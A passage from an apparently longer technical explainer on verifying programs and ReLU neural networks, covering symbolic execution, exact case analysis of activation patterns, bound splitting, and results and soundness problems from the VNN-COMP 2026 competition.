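But the proof is only as good as the solver's description of the program. If x and y are 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow and x is 1,431,655,766, then 2 * x is −1,431,655,764 and x + y is 2, so all three conditions hold. A solver that models machine arithmetic will find this input, while one that treats x and y as integers of unlimited size will wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist.

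An unsatisfiable constraint also rules out only one path. To prove that a program never crashes, the tool has to rule out every path that leads to a crash, and path explosion usually makes that impractical. A solver that runs out of time has proved nothing about the path it was working on. Symbolic execution can therefore rule out many individual paths, but a run that ends with unexplored paths doesn't prove that the whole program is free of crashes.

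### Exact checks of neural networks

The same approach works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into zero. A unit is active if its input is positive. Once a solver fixes which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula.

Take the original toy network and ask whether any input with a within 0.05 of 1 and b within 0.05 of 0.5 changes the answer to "no". Two units have four possible patterns:

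| Active units | Score | Possible in this range? |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 6a − 10b | Yes |
| h₁ only | 8a − 4b | No |
| h₂ only | −2a − 6b | No |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Both units are active throughout the range, so the lowest score is at a = 0.95 and b = 0.55, where 6a − 10b is 0.2. This proves that the answer is always "yes". If the inputs may change by 0.07, the lowest score is −0.12 and the solver returns the failing input. Multiplying the score by 100 doesn't affect either result, because the solver's check is exact and never uses the slope of the loss, so gradient masking can't hide a failure from it.

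The difficulty is that the number of patterns can double with every added unit. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units and therefore up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

Modern tools avoid most of them by calculating bounds. In the toy example, h₁ is at least 1.35 and h₂ is at most 2.7, so the score is at least 4 × 1.35 − 2 × 2.7 = 0. That isn't enough, since the score must be above zero. The bound is loose because h₁ is lowest when a is small and h₂ is highest when a is large. Splitting the range at a = 1 gives bounds of 0.1 for one half and 0.4 for the other, which completes the proof. The tool keeps splitting, on inputs or individual units, until it has proved every part, found a failure or run out of time.

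*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how far this now scales. Thirteen tools worked on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a failing input. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

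These numbers don't show that anyone can prove a large network safe in general. A typical problem concerns small changes to a single image, and a language model with four billion parameters is about 29 times as large as the biggest network in the competition. Even on image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 test problems. For the better of two such CIFAR-10 networks, it proved 35.49% of test images safe from any change allowed at ε = 8/255. That percentage is a lower limit on the network's robustness, whereas accuracy under attack gives only an upper limit.

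Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid failing input. α,β-CROWN had one such result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. One entrant, SobolBox, sampled and optimized the outputs and reported that 204 problems had no failures, though its developer acknowledges that this method is not a proof. Rounding also causes errors, because a tool may reason about exact numbers while the network runs on approximate ones.

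The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SoundnessBench contains failing inputs that PGD has difficulty finding, so a tool that reports a proof there may be wrong. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof along with its verdict, so that others can check the reasoning without trusting the tool.
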